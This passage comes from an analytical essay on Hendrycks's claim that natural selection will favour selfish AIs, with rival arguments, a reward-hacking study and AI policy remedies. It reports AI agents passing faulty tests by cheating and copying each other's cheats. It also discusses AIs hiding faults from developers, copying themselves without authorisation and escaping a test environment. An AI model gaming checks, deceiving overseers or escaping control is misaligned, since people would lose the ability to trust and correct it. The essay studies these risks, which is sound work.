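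They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. To show that it applies to AIs, he uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes breeding. To predict that it will make AIs selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody is choosing. They think the result of domesticating AIs depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal AIs.

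Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not change this. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The airline example helps balance the Boeing case, but air crashes are public and passengers know what they fear. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is more opaque than an aircraft and can fail in many more ways.

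Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in the same appendix. He argues that people have only nominal power over selection, because competition largely determines what they choose. In his view, a company that picks the most competitive AI instead of the safest one is carrying out natural selection. Selecting for unselfishness would put the company at a disadvantage, and if it waited until after release to do so, its customers might already depend on the system. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection.

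This answers only half the objection. Even if competition left developers no choice, they would still have to sell what buyers want. A dog breeder in a crowded market for family pets has little freedom, and breeds gentle dogs. If customers want obedient AIs and can recognise them, competition forces developers to supply them. Nominal control leads to dangerous AIs only when the market rewards dangerous traits or fails to penalise them.

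In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that the market favours helpful and obedient AIs over selfish ones, because companies, regulators and consumers all push for them and laboratories retrain models that misbehave. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has raised models' scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want. But higher scores are also consistent with Hendrycks's view. The textbook notes that merely appearing safer might help an AI spread, and a test score cannot always distinguish a safe model from one that only appears safe.

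The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have also criticised the comparison with domestic animals. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. Boudry quotes their objection that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control. They argue that developers select AIs for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets people control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

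Neither comparison is very convincing. Breeders also selected dogs for obedience, which affects control, and a chess program can only choose moves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues more convincingly that as AIs become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In the invented case above, this would lower the correction rate. If developers tried to correct 20% of the corner-cutting copies but their tests caught only half of these, they would correct 10%, and the corner-cutters would spread to 40% of the population instead of dying out.

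Deception could lower it further, since an AI that knew what its developers were selecting for could hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich think this reply is nearly circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They are right that hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from, but selection acts on variants wherever they came from. If flawed training produced a few deceptive systems, their deception could protect them from correction. A Darwinian account would still have to show that deceptive AIs would become more common over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

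Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish and domineering AIs would be likely if AIs "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Tierra, a contained digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small-scale precedent. Boudry recounts that it has produced parasites, deception and arms races without anyone selecting for them.

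They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AIs exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders.

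Boudry and Friederich add that a superintelligent AI would probably plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. In its summary of *Evolvable AI*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says design would speed up evolution, because AIs could improve themselves without waiting for random mutations. If AIs did plan their own evolution, Hendrycks's mechanism might not be the cause of what followed, but people would still have lost control.

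### Cheating among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) shows how quickly bad behaviour can spread among AIs. It reports 17 experiments, with designs and analyses preregistered, on about 20,000 AI agents. Each programming problem the agents received had a faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

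Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate held cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when the record showed that the check had accepted it.

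Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating spread by imitation, not selection by fitness. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, and each agent in a network had exactly one successor in the next round, whether or not it had cheated. In the Price equation, the covariance term was therefore zero, and the whole increase came from the transmission term. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of retention, so the study supports that condition, but it does not test whether cheating AIs outcompete honest ones.

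Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked in the record as accepted than when it was marked as rejected. So even if one treats the cheat itself as the thing that spreads, the label caused this difference in copying, rather than a difference between cheats.

The habit also did not last well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Selection would need a more durable way to pass the habit on, such as developers training new models on the accepted work, and Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting harm.

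The models also differed widely. The 94% figure comes from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Developers and customers therefore have variation to select from. A customer who only counted passed tests would prefer the models that cheat, while one who read the code could choose the honest model.

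## The proposed remedies and how they have fared

Most of Hendrycks's remedies try to make carelessness less rewarding, through fines, a bad reputation or a rival's retaliation. The textbook explains how such penalties could work in theory. The conduct of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 shows how much restraint they will accept without them.

### Penalties, norms and laws

Hendrycks goes back to Alice and Bob in their cells and supposes that their gang punishes anyone who confesses, with a penalty as bad as three more years in jail:

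| | Bob keeps silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps silent** | −1, −1 | −8, −3 |
| **Alice confesses** | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

Alice now does better by keeping silent if Bob does (−1 against −3), but she should still confess if he confesses (−6 against −8). The penalty turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Any penalty between one and five years has this effect, and a penalty must exceed five years to make silence best whatever Bob does. A larger penalty within that range helps because Alice needs less trust. She should keep silent if Bob's chance of keeping silent is above 75% with a two-year penalty, 50% with three years and 25% with four.

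The same reasoning applies to the two developers in the earlier example, when rushing carries a shared expected loss of 2. A penalty above 3 removes the incentive to rush first, and one above 5 makes care the best choice even against a rival who rushes. These are expected penalties, so if a regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to be four times as large. Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so the penalty has to follow the careless act rather than the catastrophe.

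Hendrycks also suggests making the players more altruistic. He writes that if Alice and Bob each cared about the other's prison sentence as much as their own, they would both stay silent. But this doesn't follow from his own numbers. If Bob confesses, they serve eight years in total if Alice stays silent and six if she confesses, so even a perfect altruist should confess if she expects him to. Altruism reduces the trust Alice needs, but she must still think Bob is at least 25% likely to stay silent. AI companies run entirely by well-meaning people would also need some trust in each other.

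For larger groups, Hendrycks distinguishes "mutual coercion", which works through norms and reputation, from "external coercion", which works through laws and sanctions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some communities exerted mutual coercion by looking down on people who ignored health measures. A rule that people had to prove their vaccination to enter a venue was external coercion.

External coercion needs somebody strong enough to apply it. In an example that Hendrycks takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, two countries choose between peace and aggression. Peace is worth 5 to each, conquering a pacifist 10, being conquered −100 and war −50, so each does better by attacking whatever the other does. A powerful third party, or "Leviathan", that fines a lone aggressor 15 and both sides of a war 200 makes peace the better choice in every case. Hendrycks's table for a world without a Leviathan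 also adds 100 in profit from trade to the value of peace. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worth less than keeping the peace (10 against 105), so trade alone would turn the game into a stag hunt.

No higher authority can force the United States and China to cooperate. Hendrycks also warns that institutions can fail through corruption, free riding and inefficiency, and that capable AIs might learn to corrupt them in ways people could not detect. The Federal Aviation Administration's deference to Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes shows that an industry can weaken its regulator even without AI.

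### Repeated play and reputation

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other without a Leviathan. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit of receiving help, and *w* the chance of another round after each one. Two players who cooperate until somebody defects can each expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects at once gets b and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when

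w > c/b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, cooperating is better than defecting only if the chance of meeting again exceeds 25%. At 50%, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 4. At 10%, cooperating is worth about 3.3, so defecting is better.

Cooperation in a repeated game breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Companies that release new models every few months seem to have many rounds ahead of them. But repeated play protects people best while the stakes are ordinary, because a developer that expects its next system to give it a decisive lead believes it is in the last round, and the threat of retaliation no longer restrains it.

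Reputation can also support cooperation between players who may never meet again. A player then gains by cooperating if the chance that others know how that player has behaved is above c/b. The Future of Life Institute publicly grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

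In November 2026 Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, applied this kind of pressure to Anthropic, the company with the best grade. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that it has itself described as dangerous. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

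This fits awkwardly with an argument that blames incentives shared by every developer. If the highest-graded company attracts the most prominent condemnation, its rivals may conclude that better grades bring little benefit. According to the statement's introduction, the reason for the choice is that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation commercially. Reputation does stop working as an incentive if a company can easily earn a good one. A C+ is also compatible with both views, since the best company in a group may still be unsafe.

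### Standards, liability, chips and treaties

The textbook's policy proposals, mostly in chapters 1 and 8, change different parts of the calculation:

| Policy | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|
| Safety standards and regulation | Every developer has to pay for safety work, so skipping it brings less advantage |
| Legal liability | Developers pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people |
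| Taxation | More of the gains from AI go to the public, which shrinks the winner's prize |
| Public ownership | Developers no longer have to satisfy investors |
| Compute governance | Controls on advanced chips make a forbidden training run harder to carry out or hide |
| International agreements | A state can hold back without fearing that it is the only one |

Liability is most useful for the harms that the stag hunt objection leaves out, those that would be terrible for society but that the responsible company would survive. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, so courts may soon test this remedy. But a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of liability stops growing once the possible harm becomes catastrophic.

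Public ownership removes the pressure from investors, but a state may be racing too. Hendrycks also points out that the Chernobyl reactor exploded even though it was a state project without international competitors. Compute governance looks more promising. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which officials can count and only a few companies can make. Compute governance raises the chance of catching those who break an agreement, so the penalties can be smaller, though it does not impose them itself.

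Hendrycks suggests that states seeking international agreements start with strict domestic regulation. Because such regulation is costly, it is a more believable sign than a speech that a state is willing to accept a shared standard. That signal could be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The 2023 paper proposes three interventions on the AIs themselves to counter selection for selfishness. Developers could design the AIs' motivations so that harming people does not appeal to them, constrain their actions so that some kinds of defection are impossible, or build institutions in which AIs keep one another in check. The textbook calls the last an AI Leviathan and warns that its members might collude against people. All three cost money or reduce performance, so a developer under pressure has the same reason to skip them as to skip other safety work.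 The policies in the table are needed to make them worth adopting for developers.

### Deterrence between states

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had become an adviser to Scale AI that year while also advising Musk's xAI.

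The strategy has three parts. The first is deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. The third is competitiveness, which includes making AI chips at home and using AI in the military.

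Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival succeeded and rely on intelligence about a computer program. Because waiting too long would leave a state with nothing to threaten, it might strike early and by mistake. A state that feared sabotage could also bury or scatter its data centres, which would make its intentions harder to read.

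Deterrence is compatible with Hendrycks's earlier argument in one respect, because sabotage is a penalty for defecting that rivals can impose without a Leviathan. If sabotage reliably harmed a state more than rushing could help it, both sides would have reason to hold back. Competitiveness is harder to reconcile with the textbook, because building chip factories and military AI for protection worsens the security dilemma Hendrycks had warned about. He had also written that states could ease the pressure by signalling restraint, but the strategy is better suited to helping states that don't trust each other survive than to building trust.

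### What companies promised and what they did

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Hendrycks cites the clause as a mechanism for cooperation. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and no one can penalise it for deciding that a rival does not qualify. By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and OpenAI and its rivals were still competing.

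In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than silent copying, but the provision still allows one careless developer to lower the standard at another, as the race argument predicts. It could discourage carelessness only if the careless developer did not want OpenAI to become less cautious.

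Anthropic's change was larger. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had committed to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a nonbinding framework, after saying that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete, according to a CNN report reproduced by Currier (2026) in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that one developer pausing while others moved ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now commits to holding back only if it is in the lead.

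Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would continue whatever it did. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to moving more safely, and a company gives up that influence when it makes its restraint depend on theirs. The condition about the lead is also weak because, when several companies are close together, each can believe that another is ahead. Anthropic's change of policy is some of the best evidence for Hendrycks's claim that safety-minded companies yield to competition, since the company gave competition as a reason. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Joe Benton (2026) also blames competition in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies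 accountable*: "the cost of falling behind is too high."

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026, however, suggests that it does not always put speed first. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

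The sacrifice was limited, though. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) described in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so caution may have been profitable. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about its reputation. In July it admitted losing control of AI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. The shelving shows that competitive pressure does not always prevail, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay could make it lose the race.

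### From promises to a shared limit

By then, several companies were asking for restraint that would bind all of them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had called in June 2026 for an option to collectively slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, and Millar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduced a statement in which leaders of rival laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

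Such statements are easy to make, so a better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would bind it too. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. That would count against Anthropic's sincerity if the bills were good. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that some government action will be necessary but argues that regulations often backfire and should be as simple as possible. A company could oppose a bill for that reason or use the reason as an excuse, and we can't tell which from its opposition alone.

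On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity.

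Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If so, a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. In the prison example, this would be a defection that goes unpunished because nobody detects it. Still, exchanging figures is a small act of reciprocity, and laboratories can disagree about how to measure capability while wanting a limit.

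Hendrycks has moved to a blunter remedy, an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which he called for at the DealBook Summit on November 18 (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Under the pause, companies could still sell access to their existing models, make them more secure, and build narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

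The proposal follows from the game theory in two ways. Companies lose less by cooperating if they keep their revenue, and a pause without an end date gives them no known last round to prepare for. But a developer also gains the most from cheating during a pause, because everyone else has stopped. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcement would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

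That claim is probably too strong for the largest training runs today, since inspectors could concentrate on chip makers and big data centres. It becomes more plausible if better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Inspectors would then have to watch many more computers, and states that had accepted visits to a few data centres might refuse the wider inspections.
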